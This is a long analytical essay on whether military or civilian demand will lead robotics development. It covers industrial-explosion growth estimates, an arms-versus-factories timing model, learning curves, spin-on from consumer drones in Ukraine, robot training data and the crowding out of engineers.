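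Japan, Germany and South Korea, which Kumar also presents as models, adopted robots at scale under their own national programmes. Governments can evidently promote factory robots to support exports or make up for a shortage of workers, so a national robot strategy is weak evidence of a military motive.

Michael Robbins, who heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, made a more explicitly military argument to a House subcommittee in April 2026. In *Testimony of Michael Robbins*, Robbins (2026) calls robotics a "strategic asset" and points out that Chinese factories installed about 276,000 industrial robots in 2023, more than seven times the American total of about 37,600. His trade association's members make robots and drones, and they would gain from the tax credits, cheap loans and restrictions on Chinese competitors that he asked Congress for.

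Robbins's best argument is the history of small drones. Scale and state support helped Chinese companies take most of the civilian market, and American production shrank. Commercial drones then became weapons in Ukraine, and the United States had too few factories that could make them. The precedent shows how a civilian industry can become a military one within a few years. It applies better to walking robots and uncrewed vehicles, which an army can use directly, than to a welding arm, whose only military value is in what the factory makes.

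The US government has begun to act on this reasoning for some inputs. In 2025 the Defense Department partnered with the mining company MP Materials to build a complete American supply chain for rare-earth magnets, and Robbins wants Congress to do the same for sensors, power electronics and other robot components. The partnership is better evidence than any plan or speech that a defence ministry will pay for industrial capacity. But the magnets also go into missiles, cars and power equipment, so the partnership shows little about how much the Pentagon values factory robots.

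### Robots that build robots

The argument becomes much stronger if robots can build more robots. A country that builds more factories today soon runs out of workers to staff them. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, their owners could reinvest the output in new factories, and capacity would grow like savings at compound interest. A country's strength would then depend heavily on its doubling time, which is how long its stock of robots or factories takes to double with this reinvestment.

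Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides this growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better management would triple it and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories build factories. In the third, nanotechnology lets tiny machines build things much faster than large ones can.

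Davidson and Hadshar think robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks. They base this on biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly, but not that engineers will learn to build machines that do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, described a similar sequence to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He expects a company with superintelligent AI to buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, much as governments converted civilian factories in past wars. Cars and robots use many similar materials and components, and the world already makes millions of cars a year. Unskilled people would do much of the early work, with an AI coaching them through each step by phone. The new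 factories would make mining machines, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids.

Car factories couldn't supply every part, however. Tesla's Optimus humanoid uses 14 harmonic reducers, according to Cheung, so a million similar robots would need 14 million of these gears, which are not a standard car part. Converted plants could probably make frames, motors and batteries long before they could make enough of the gears.

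### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in the second stage in two ways, one of which compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value (5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1). Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make factories two to four times faster, and they think running day and night would outweigh the labour costs the estimate leaves out. They settle on about one year or less.

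Their other method is to calculate how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour as an average worker would do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories. A fast-growing robot population would need new ones, and building them quickly would also cost more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it on the assumption that cheap AI replaces the human mental work in making a robot. The result is again about a year.

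The note acknowledges that its second method is the weaker one. A robot earns $240,000 a year only while human labour remains expensive, and millions of robots competing for the same jobs would push wages down. The note is also slightly inconsistent, since one line in its appendix gives the initial doubling time as "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, though with human workers in the factories and ordinary demand.

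In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, relies more on what each industry needs from the others than on wages. Binder assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, already exists and can operate machinery. The method, input-output analysis, dates from the 1930s, when the economist Wassily Leontief began recording what every industry buys from every other. American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

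An invented economy with 100 identical machines shows how the method works. In a year, each machine can either smelt four tonnes of steel or assemble two new machines, and each new machine takes two tonnes of steel. If all 100 assemble, they have no steel. The stock grows fastest when 50 smelt 200 tonnes and the other 50 turn it into 100 new machines, which doubles the stock. If each machine could smelt only two tonnes, 67 would have to smelt, and the stock would grow by 67%. A slow step anywhere in the chain therefore ties up machines and slows the growth of the whole economy.

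Binder does this calculation for 402 American industries, using government tables for 2017 and the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which all of them can grow together. Output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the owners reinvested only half of the output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Robots and computer chips are such a small part of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result. Mining is only about 1% of output, so costlier minerals would not matter much either. Giving up fossil fuels would matter more, pushing the doubling time closer to two years.

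For military power, the important result is what a head start is worth. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival has four times the rival's production (2 × 2 = 4). The advantage is smaller at slower rates:

| Doubling time | Production of a country two years ahead, as a multiple of its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 |
| 20 months | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 2 |
| 20 years | 1.07 |

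A two-year industrial lead matters very little at normal growth rates, but it could decide a war if the economy were doubling rapidly. A state that expected this would have a strong reason to automate first. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the race for industrial dominance.

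The fourfold advantage would develop gradually. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production takes several years to double, because the economy starts with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. A country that started two years early would therefore lead by much less than fourfold for most of that period.

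Binder's estimate also supports Davidson and Hadshar's less than it seems to. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their comparison of factory output and capital, and both estimates use American data on what existing plants cost and produce. If those plants would perform very differently without people, both estimates would be wrong in the same way.

### Arms or factories

A state that could multiply its factories would still have to decide when to stop and make weapons. Suppose that it has capital worth K, which can produce either arms or more capital, and that capital grows at a rate g when the state reinvests everything. The state expects a war in T years and wants as many arms as possible on the day it starts. If it builds factories first and switches to arms s years before the war, it will have:

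arms = g × K × e^(g × (T − s)) × s

The exponential term is the growth in capital before the switch. The rest is what that capital then produces in s years. Switching later gives the state more capital but less time to use it. The two effects balance when s = 1/g, which is also the time a factory takes to produce its own value. A new factory is worth building only if enough time remains for it to produce more arms than the state could have made instead of building it.

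If capital doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the state should switch 1.4 years before the war. If capital doubles every 20 years, g is 0.035 and it should switch 29 years before. The table shows the first case for a state with $100 billion of capital and a war five years away.

| Years spent building factories | Capital at the switch | Arms when war begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $347 billion |
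| 2 | $400 billion | $832 billion |
| 3.6 | $1,180 billion | $1,180 billion |
| 4.5 | $2,260 billion | $784 billion |

By waiting 3.6 years to start making arms, the state ends up with more than three times as many as if it had started at once. In the slow economy, the ideal time to switch is 29 years before the war, so a state with five years left should make only arms. The shorter the doubling time, then, the more reason a state that fears war has to buy robots that manufacture rather than robots that fight.

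States rarely know when a war will start. Suppose capital left in factories grows by g a year, and the risk that war comes before the state can use that capital is h, the same every year. On average, the state does better by waiting to build arms if g is greater than h. With a 5% yearly chance of war, the state should build factories if capital doubles every year and arms if it doubles every 20 years.

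This rule is dangerous if taken literally. If g is always greater than h, the state always puts off making arms and has none when war comes. At 5% a year, the chance of war within five years is about 22%, and no sensible government would accept that risk of facing an invasion unarmed in return for a larger average arsenal. Being unarmed would also make war more likely, because a rival who sees the factories multiplying knows it will be relatively weaker next year and may attack before the state switches to making arms. A more realistic state would first make enough arms to deter an attack and put only what remains into factories. A state with nuclear weapons may already have that deterrent.

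The model makes several other assumptions that affect the timing:

- Factories can switch to arms instantly and at no cost. Real plants need retooling, so the state should start earlier.
- Arms keep their value. Drones go out of date quickly, which is a reason to make them later.
- The stock of arms on the first day decides the war. In a long war, factories keep producing after it starts, so they are worth more, unless the enemy can destroy them.
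- The state reinvests everything. People also need food, housing and medicine, and what they consume slows growth.

### Repair, hands and tacit knowledge

The fast case depends on machines that can run and repair factories with little human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when a more demanding condition might be met, in which AI systems and their machines could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is 50 years.

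Repair is one of Lee's main reasons for doubt. A human body can work for decades in many conditions, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would never make economic sense. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock saves $5,040 a week in wages and pays for itself in about six weeks. If that robot broke down every week, it would pay for itself only if each repair cost less than $5,040.

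Moderate unreliability would matter less. Cutting a robot's lifespan to a tenth would raise its cost over time roughly tenfold, and Binder finds that a tenfold price rise would hardly slow growth. If factory machines normally last ten years, robots that last one year might be good enough, but robots that last a week would not be.

Lee also doubts that robots will soon have hands as good as people's. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that the larger problem is poor control, as it was for self-driving cars, and that better AI could do much more with today's robot bodies. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks. Lee partly agrees. He thinks that if robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign equipment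 with bigger knobs and still get most of the benefit.

The third problem is tacit knowledge, practical skill that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies can profit from training AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, and that more capable systems will learn the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be large, since chip factories have probably already automated most routine tasks.

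This objection is more serious for a rival that tries to catch up by copying the machines than for a state that automates its own factories, because that state still has its experts. Tacit knowledge may therefore slow the growth of automated industry while making the leading state's advantage last longer.

Hard power also doesn't require the complete self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee discuss. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with people carrying parts, making repairs and dealing with surprises. AI would still depend on humans, but a country's capacity to make weapons would be transformed. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Lee answers that the remaining tasks are scattered, so people would have to be on site at a mine in Chile or able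 to climb a particular telephone pole to fix a broken cable. Workers with the right skills in the right place would run short much sooner than Binder's average of one task in 20 suggests.

Lee also thinks it will take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, repairable robots. He has seen simpler machines spread slowly. Six years after he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, they still were not, although the company that made them had grown a great deal.

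Cotra replies that a steady trend would be worth extrapolating once it had begun, as with solar panels. If sales of full-size humanoids doubled every year from the 7,000 or so of 2025, and none of the robots wore out, the total would pass 10 million in 2035 and 100 million in 2038, which is 13 years and well within Lee's range of 10 to 20. They therefore disagree less about how fast production can grow than about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend. Cotra would watch for better robotic hands and for machines taking over more of the work in chip factories and power stations, while Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily their owners can repair them.

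## The case that civilian markets will lead

The view that civilian markets will lead starts from the fact that civilians usually buy more robots than states do, and buy them more regularly, though states may value some robots more highly than any business does. Large orders from households, warehouses and factories, year after year, give manufacturers a reason to make each model cheaper and more reliable than the last. Armies can then adapt these robots for much less than it would cost to develop their own.

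*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, along with 16 million drones and 570,000 robotic arms. Ukraine's Defence Ministry was contracting 25,000 ground robots in 2026, about one for every 1,300 wheeled robots made the year before. A vacuum cleaner is much simpler than a tracked vehicle that carries ammunition, so the comparison exaggerates the civilian lead. But both need motors, batteries and sensors, and a supplier that makes these parts by the million can sell them cheaply to anyone.

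### The learning curve

The cost of making a product tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers remove unnecessary parts and suppliers build specialised machines. Economists call this pattern a learning curve:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

Here r is the learning rate, the fall in cost with each doubling, and d is the number of doublings. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd takes 20% as a reasonable rate for robots because solar power followed it and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Todd starts with humanoids that cost about $100,000 each and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. In the table, those 10,000 count as all the humanoids ever made.

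| Doublings | Humanoids ever made | Cost at a 5% rate | Cost at a 20% rate | Cost at a 40% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | $85,700 | $51,200 | $21,600 |
| 5 | 320,000 | $77,400 | $32,800 | $7,800 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | $59,900 | $10,700 | $600 |

The result depends heavily on the rate. The $600 humanoid is not believable because learning cannot push the cost below the price of materials. Todd's starting price is also too high for the cheaper models now on sale. The consultancy Deloitte puts the average price of a humanoid for industrial use at $14,000 to $18,000 in 2026.

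The curve shows why an army benefits from sharing a market with civilians. Suppose an army buys 10,000 of Todd's humanoids a year and the learning rate is 20%. If nobody else buys any, makers will have produced 60,000 after five years and each will cost $56,200. If civilians also buy 90,000 a year, the total will reach 510,000 and the cost will fall to $28,200, about half as much. Civilians gain far less from the army, since without its orders they would pay $29,200, or about $1,000 more.

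The same arithmetic favours armies when a product is new. Increasing the total built from 100 robots to 10,000 cuts the cost by 77%, and so does increasing it from 10,000 to 1 million. An army that bought nearly all of the first 10,000 could therefore lower the price by as large a percentage as the civilians who bought the next 990,000. But civilians already make many of the early purchases of humanoids. Denain and Rivière find that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can do little useful work.

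Steady orders matter too, since a manufacturer will not invest in a specialised production line for a customer who may disappear. In the Second World War, governments converted car factories to make military vehicles. Output grew enormously for several years, then dropped sharply as soon as demand ended.

Robot prices follow the curve only loosely. Chinese makers of four-legged robots are led by Unitree, whose designs draw partly on military-funded research. These companies have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, with entry-level models at about $1,600. At a 20% learning rate, total output would have to double about ten times, a thousandfold increase, for prices to fall that far. Yet annual production had grown only from a few thousand to about 81,000 by 2025. Simpler designs and thin profit margins probably explain much of the difference.

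Industrial arms fit the curve better, but they also show that a large civilian market doesn't guarantee rapid progress. Factories had 5 million arms in use in 2025 and installed just over 600,000 that year. At that pace, total output would take at least eight years to double. A 20% price fall over eight years is slightly less than 3% a year, which is close to the annual fall of about 3% that Deloitte expects until 2030.

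### Beyond Spinoff

A spin-off is a military technology that passes into civilian use, and a spin-on is a civilian technology that an army adopts. In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), Branscomb, Carter and colleagues examined both at a time when American defence budgets were shrinking and Japanese companies were winning markets from American ones. According to the bookseller Menrva Books' description of the book, they concluded that spin-off was at best a "weak and expensive substitute" for supporting commercial technology directly.

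Lewis Branscomb, a former chief scientist of IBM, made part of this case in a lecture to Japanese engineers, *Dual Use Technologies* (Branscomb, 1990). He argued that a technology's age determines whether it flows from military to civilian use or the other way. A young technology does something new but is expensive and made in small numbers, which suits a military buyer. Once it matures, companies compete to make it slightly better and cheaper each year, and civilian demand takes over. Microelectronics had already gone through this change. The military had stimulated its early development, but by 1990 the US government accounted for less than 10% of the market, and armed forces took most of their chip technology from civilian industry.

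Military research had also become a smaller part of the world's total. Branscomb (1991), in *America's Emerging Technology Policy*, notes that the US military accounted for a third of all public and private research and development in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1960 and a seventh by 1991. Most successful spin-offs dated from soon after the Second World War, when American companies did much less research of their own.

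Japanese electronics companies developed even young technologies without a military customer. They put a new technology into a cheap consumer product first, learned to make it in large numbers, and only then used it in more expensive equipment. Branscomb calls this "trickle-up". A robotics company could do the same by starting with toys or vacuum cleaners.

An army could save a lot of money by buying adapted commercial products instead of specially developed ones. In the late 1980s Raytheon, a defence contractor, announced a toughened military version of a new commercial computer, the VAX, for about 30% more than the original. A computer that a contractor developed specially for the military might cost ten times as much as its commercial equivalent.

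But Raytheon's computer did not sell well, because the armed services were slow to accept commercial equipment. *Dual Use Technology* (Bailey, 1993) reports that Pentagon buyers had long treated commercial products as a last resort, until a 1992 law required them to consider such products first. It adds that some companies refused defence work because the government insisted on making their inventions available to competitors. An army can therefore miss the benefits of a civilian market that is well ahead of it.

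Branscomb also thought that finished products rarely crossed between the two sectors. Manufacturing tools, engineers and general knowledge crossed more easily. Hughes, for example, used the same team to build commercial and military communications satellites. So an army is unlikely to want a robot vacuum cleaner, but it may well want the distance sensors, the mapping software or the people who designed them.

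The argument is weaker for new technologies, because in Branscomb's account the military often leads at the start. Bailey lists computers, semiconductors, jet engines and aircraft among the products that owed their commercial viability to early federal research money. The theory therefore predicts civilian leadership most clearly for mature robots, such as industrial arms and small drones, and less clearly for humanoids, which are still expensive and unreliable.

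### Ding on wide adoption

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy has done more to decide which countries became leading powers than leadership in a few fast-growing sectors. A state that accepts that civilians will buy most robots might still want to control the industry that makes them, but Ding thinks this is often the wrong goal.

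*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea of general-purpose technologies to armed forces. These technologies keep improving, have many different uses and make other technologies more productive. Electricity and computers qualify, but the uses of aircraft engines are too limited. Civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so most of its development happens outside the military. Armies that can draw on a large civilian base of engineers, factories and infrastructure therefore benefit most.

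Their main example is electricity. In 1904 Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak for its armed forces to take full advantage of them. Russian electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. An army can buy or invent one impressive device without being able to equip every unit with electric power, radios and fire control.

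Ding's later example is Japan, whose lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics worried many American commentators in the late twentieth century. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that productivity in the Japanese industries that made information technology kept pace with the United States, but the industries that used it heavily fell far behind. Ding credits wide adoption largely to education that gives many people basic engineering skills, and doubts that central planning can spread a general technology to small and medium-sized businesses.

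If this argument applies to robots, a country gains more power from thousands of ordinary companies using them than from one famous robot maker or a separate military industry. But today's robots may not be general enough for it to apply. Ding doesn't count electric vehicles as a general-purpose technology, and an arm that welds car bodies seems no more general than a car. A robot that could do most manual work would be a much better candidate.

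The argument also does not clearly favour countries with less state planning. Factories in China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, a measure of adoption rather than invention. A better test would be whether small Chinese companies outside the car and electronics industries also use robots productively.

Another weakness of the argument is its time scale. The key electrical inventions date from the 1870s and 1880s, but their military uses kept spreading until after the First World War. A government that expects a war in five years cannot wait decades for civilian adoption to strengthen its army.

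### How consumer drones went to war

Small drones are the best example of spin-on in robotics. A quadcopter, which flies on four propellers, stays level by constantly measuring its tilt and rotation and adjusting each motor. Smartphones had already created a huge market for cheap motion sensors, cameras and satellite-navigation chips. In 2013 the Shenzhen company DJI began selling the Phantom, a ready-to-fly quadcopter that cost less than $1,000. Hobbyists built faster drones from separate motors, frames and flight controllers, and raced them while watching through video goggles.

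Russian and Ukrainian troops used DJI's camera drones to find targets and drop grenades. They also attached explosives to racing-style drones to make the first-person-view drones that now threaten every vehicle near the front. Early in the war, one of these attack drones typically cost about $500, so an army could buy about 23 of them for the average price of one of Ukraine's ground robots.

According to Denain and Rivière, production of first-person-view drones began in small workshops, at first without conventional factories, and rose to more than 2 million a year. This was possible because other companies had already solved the hard manufacturing problems. Deloitte's list of the parts in an advanced drone includes microcontrollers, lithium batteries, radios, satellite navigation and motion sensors, nearly all of which are also used in consumer electronics.

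Military demand for some of these parts is tiny compared with civilian demand. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion miniature sensors a year. If 2 million attack drones each carried one camera and five sensors, they would use about 0.03% of each year's output of either part. An army that had to build a camera industry from nothing would pay far more for the same drone.

However, cheap civilian parts made armies dependent on the companies and countries that supplied them. DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and in September 2023 China began to restrict exports of some drones and components. Ukrainian workshops relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so they had to find other suppliers, buy through intermediaries or learn to make the parts themselves. The United States had a similar problem when Congress barred the Pentagon from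 buying Chinese drones in 2019, because by then few American companies could match DJI's prices.

This dependence weakens the case for leaving drones to the market. Spin-on works best for an army when the leading civilian companies are in its own country or a friendly one. Otherwise the state may have to pay for a domestic industry that the civilian market would not support, as the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International has urged Congress to do.

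Civilian demand also did not produce everything a drone needs in war. Wedding photographers and racing pilots had no enemy trying to jam their radio links, so they had little reason to pay for fibre-optic cables or software that can follow a target after losing the signal, and armies paid for those instead. Consumer drones had also benefited from defence spending before any army adopted them, because satellite navigation began as a military system.

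### The shortage of robot data

The market for robot skills is much smaller than the enormous market for physical parts. Robots still handle unfamiliar objects badly, and civilian buyers may be better able than armies to fix this because their robots could record far more experience.

Epoch AI, which also published Denain and Rivière's work, based its 1% estimate for the computing power of manipulation models on 26 models that developers had tested on real robots. It fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when they appeared and compared it with the trend for frontier AI models. The two trends were about 44 times apart at the start of 2018 and about 100 times apart in August 2025, so the gap had not been closing. The estimate is rough because the 90% confidence interval for the manipulation trend spans a factor of about 20.

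Some of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also build much larger language models, such as Google. These companies could train their manipulation models with more computing power if they expected it to help. Epoch AI therefore thinks the key constraint is something else, and it points to data, citing robotics experts and public presentations. One presentation compared some of the largest public robot datasets with the far larger training set of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The evidence is indirect, and Epoch AI adds that poor hardware may also limit progress.

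According to Michael, who writes a newsletter on AI, robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data. They use small language and vision models to understand commands and identify objects, and those are already good enough for that. A new frontier model therefore rarely makes a robot more skilful, although Michael thinks this could change.

Civilian robots might supply a great deal of training data. A warehouse robot that picked up an object every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would make 7,200 attempts a day, and 1,000 such robots would make 7.2 million. The largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes. Ukraine's ground robots completed 203,019 logistics and evacuation missions in the first 11 months of 2026, which is about as many episodes as 28 of these warehouse robots would record in one day. Each mission lasts much longer than a pick, but robots learn mainly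 about driving over rough ground from these missions, and very little about using hands.

Training data needs variety as well as volume. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that warehouse robots can reliably pick thousands of types of object. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets, calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. Those failures could be especially useful for training, because they show what the robot has not yet learned. Homes would provide even more varied data, though owners might object to a robot recording inside them.

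Besides deploying robots, companies can get data by paying people to control them remotely and recording their movements, or by using videos and simulations. A defence ministry could fund any of these. Civilian data may also stay with the company that collects it. Coefficient Giving leaves open whether market share leads to better data, which then leads to better robots and a larger share. If it does, the benefit might go to one large warehouse operator rather than to civilian robotics in general.

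### Slow sales and impatient investors

Civilian robots can only collect this data if people buy them, and people won't buy many until they work. In early 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots that navigate were already delivering food, moving goods and inspecting infrastructure, but most robots that handle objects were still in laboratories. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, had shown a robot using keys, but its success rate across a set of similarly difficult tasks averaged about 52%, compared with more than 99% for successful warehouse robots.

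The main problem is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places without much retraining. Unlike construction sites and kitchens, warehouses can be set up to limit what a robot has to handle, so a robot can earn money there before it becomes general-purpose. Civilian buyers may therefore pay for millions of robots that do a few things well and still leave the hardest problems for others to solve.

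Some civilian markets are growing. Rivière and Denain put warehouse robotics at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, with growth of 15% to 20%, and robots that clean floors and mow lawns at another $10 billion. By contrast, Deloitte reports that annual sales of industrial robot arms have stayed at roughly 500,000 units since 2021. It expects only modest growth if companies do not fix poor data, difficult integration and cyber security problems.

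Slow growth is a particular problem for companies that rely on venture capital, since funds usually have to return money to their own investors within about ten years. Branscomb gives the example of the microwave oven, a good product that took about 15 years to make a profit. Raytheon developed it from its wartime work on radar, sold expensive models to restaurants and joined with a refrigerator maker to reach households. A robotics start-up with the same prospects might run out of money before it became profitable.

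This shortage of patient money is one reason ABI Research expects robotics companies to turn to defence. It cites Skydio, an American drone maker that has benefited from defence contracts and from policies against Chinese competitors. In 2023 Skydio stopped selling drones to consumers, the market in which DJI had grown, to concentrate on businesses and governments. This doesn't show that military customers paid for Skydio's original technology.

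A company that makes this move can lose much of the advantage of civilian scale. Meeting Western armies' rules on security and Chinese parts raises its costs, so ordinary buyers have less reason to return. But some defence work requires few changes. ABI Research sees much of the immediate opportunity in factories that make munitions, aircraft and electronics, where robots inspect parts, move materials and assemble equipment much as they do in civilian plants.

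Household robots could still quickly shift investment toward civilian uses. Rivière and Denain think a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large consumer market even at about $20,000. At that price, sales to 835,000 households would equal the $16.7 billion factories spend on industrial robot installations in a year. Physical Intelligence's robots can already fold laundry in unfamiliar homes, but they don't yet clean kitchens reliably.

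## The case that military money diverts engineers

Military and civilian robot makers both need engineers who can design joints, write control software and diagnose faulty grippers. Critics of military spending argue that an engineer who works on a weapon is unavailable to civilian industry, so even a modest military share of robotics investment could slow the development of civilian robots that would otherwise have led the field.

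### Melman, Kaldor and roboticists' objections

Seymour Melman, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, developed this argument in *Our Depleted Society* (1965) and *The Permanent War Economy* (1974). He thought the Cold War burdened the United States with far more than taxes, because it tied up many of the country's engineers while industries such as machine tools and shipbuilding fell behind foreign competitors. Unlike a machine tool, a tank can't be used to make other goods. Melman also thought engineers learned bad habits in defence work. Many contracts repaid a company's costs and added a profit, so a cheaper design earned the company nothing extra.

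His complaint applies much better to robots built for fighting than to robots built for manufacturing. A factory arm keeps producing goods no matter who paid for it, so a state that buys industrial robots for strategic reasons may still add to civilian output.

Mary Kaldor, a British scholar of war, argued in *The Baroque Arsenal* (1981) that arms companies compete to improve the types of weapon that armed forces already own, such as tanks, fighter aircraft and warships. Each generation costs much more than the last but performs only slightly better, and its complexity makes it harder to maintain. Engineers who spend their careers on these improvements become expert at problems that no civilian customer has.

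Some roboticists object for moral reasons. The American roboticist Benjamin Kuipers has long refused military research funding, partly to show that a career in the field is possible without it. Companies more often restrict how customers use their products. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers to put weapons on its general-purpose robots. It also joined Unitree, Agility Robotics and three other robotics organisations in an open letter calling for regulation of such weapons. Roboticist Ludovic Righetti and SIPRI arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin consider these efforts very narrow and want roboticists to agree on broader limits (*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, 2026).

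Investors object less to arms makers than they did in the 2010s, when responsible-investment rules often excluded such companies along with gambling and tobacco firms. According to Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026), an essay critical of private finance in the arms industry, Russia's invasion of Ukraine made many European investors see defence as a responsible investment.

Critics argue on economic grounds that military money may leave fewer engineers for civilian robots, keep what engineers on military projects learn secret, and lead them to design machines that only an army could use. These effects can occur separately. An army that published all its robot software would still employ the people who wrote it, and a secret project could produce a gripper useful to warehouses.

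### Secrecy and designs that suit only armies

States have a reason to keep cheaper robot designs from their rivals, but *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) describes the vast majority of American defence research as unclassified. A company can still keep unclassified results to itself, and export controls can stop it from sharing them abroad.

Open civilian work is easy to adapt for military use. The Robot Operating System, free software that roboticists created for civilian use, now has a military version called ROS-M. Ukrainian companies build attack drones with Betaflight, an open-source program for flying multi-rotor drones. Civilian engineers therefore contribute to military robots without changing jobs, and critics who count only people on defence payrolls miss this contribution.

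Attempts to prevent such reuse could also hurt civilian robotics. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers of high-risk software might check users' identities, release the software in stages or leave out some functions. A hospital laboratory would face the same checks as an arms company. Partly for this reason, they warn that closing robotics research indiscriminately would do great damage.

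The record of large American contractors gives some support to the claim about designs. Howell and colleagues find that these companies merged into a much smaller group over recent decades, and that the quality of their innovations declined relative to the rest of the private sector even as their profits and assets grew. Kaldor described a similar industry. Critics also argue that Air Force requirements made numerical control, the automatic control of machine tools, too elaborate for ordinary workshops.

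The war in Ukraine has produced cheap attack drones that are nearly the opposite of baroque weapons. Kaldor's theory mainly concerned armed forces in peacetime, when few weapons are tested in combat and officers can keep asking for improvements. If she was right, the robots least useful to civilians will come from rich countries preparing for a war rather than from countries fighting one.

### When the number of engineers is fixed

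The claim that military money diverts engineers depends on how quickly a country can find more of them. Suppose a country has 10,000 robotics engineers, who each cost $200,000 a year. Civilian companies spend $1.6 billion on 8,000 of them, and the defence ministry spends $400 million on the other 2,000. The ministry then adds $200 million to its budget to try to hire 1,000 more.

If nobody new can do the work, the ministry has to outbid the companies. Total spending is now $2.2 billion for the same 10,000 people:

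pay = total spending ÷ number of engineers = $2.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = $220,000

The ministry's $600 million now pays for 2,727 engineers, and the companies' unchanged $1.6 billion pays for 7,273. Civilian robotics has lost 727 engineers without any company cutting its budget. The extra $200 million has all gone into higher pay, and the country does the same amount of research as before.

The next table compares this with two cases in which higher pay attracts more engineers.

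| How the number of engineers responds | Pay | Military engineers | Civilian engineers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | $220,000 | 2,727 | 7,273 | 10,000 |
| It grows about half as fast as pay | $213,100 | 2,815 | 7,508 | 10,323 |
| It grows as much as employers want | $200,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |

Economists call the loss of civilian research "crowding out". In this example, the loss disappears only if the country can find new engineers without raising pay.

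Refusals to do military work would protect civilian robotics only if more than 7,273 of the 10,000 engineers took part, because the ministry could otherwise fill all 2,727 of its posts. If half of the engineers refused, the ministry could hire from the other half. This would change who builds the weapons, but civilian companies would lose just as many people.

How quickly the number of robotics engineers can grow depends partly on how narrowly one defines the field. A country cannot train many new engineers in a year, but a robotics company can hire from car makers or video-game studios. Those industries would then bear some of the loss of engineers to a military robotics boom. Immigration also helps. Much American defence work is closed to foreigners, but civilian companies could hire them to replace citizens who left for defence jobs, if visa rules allowed it.

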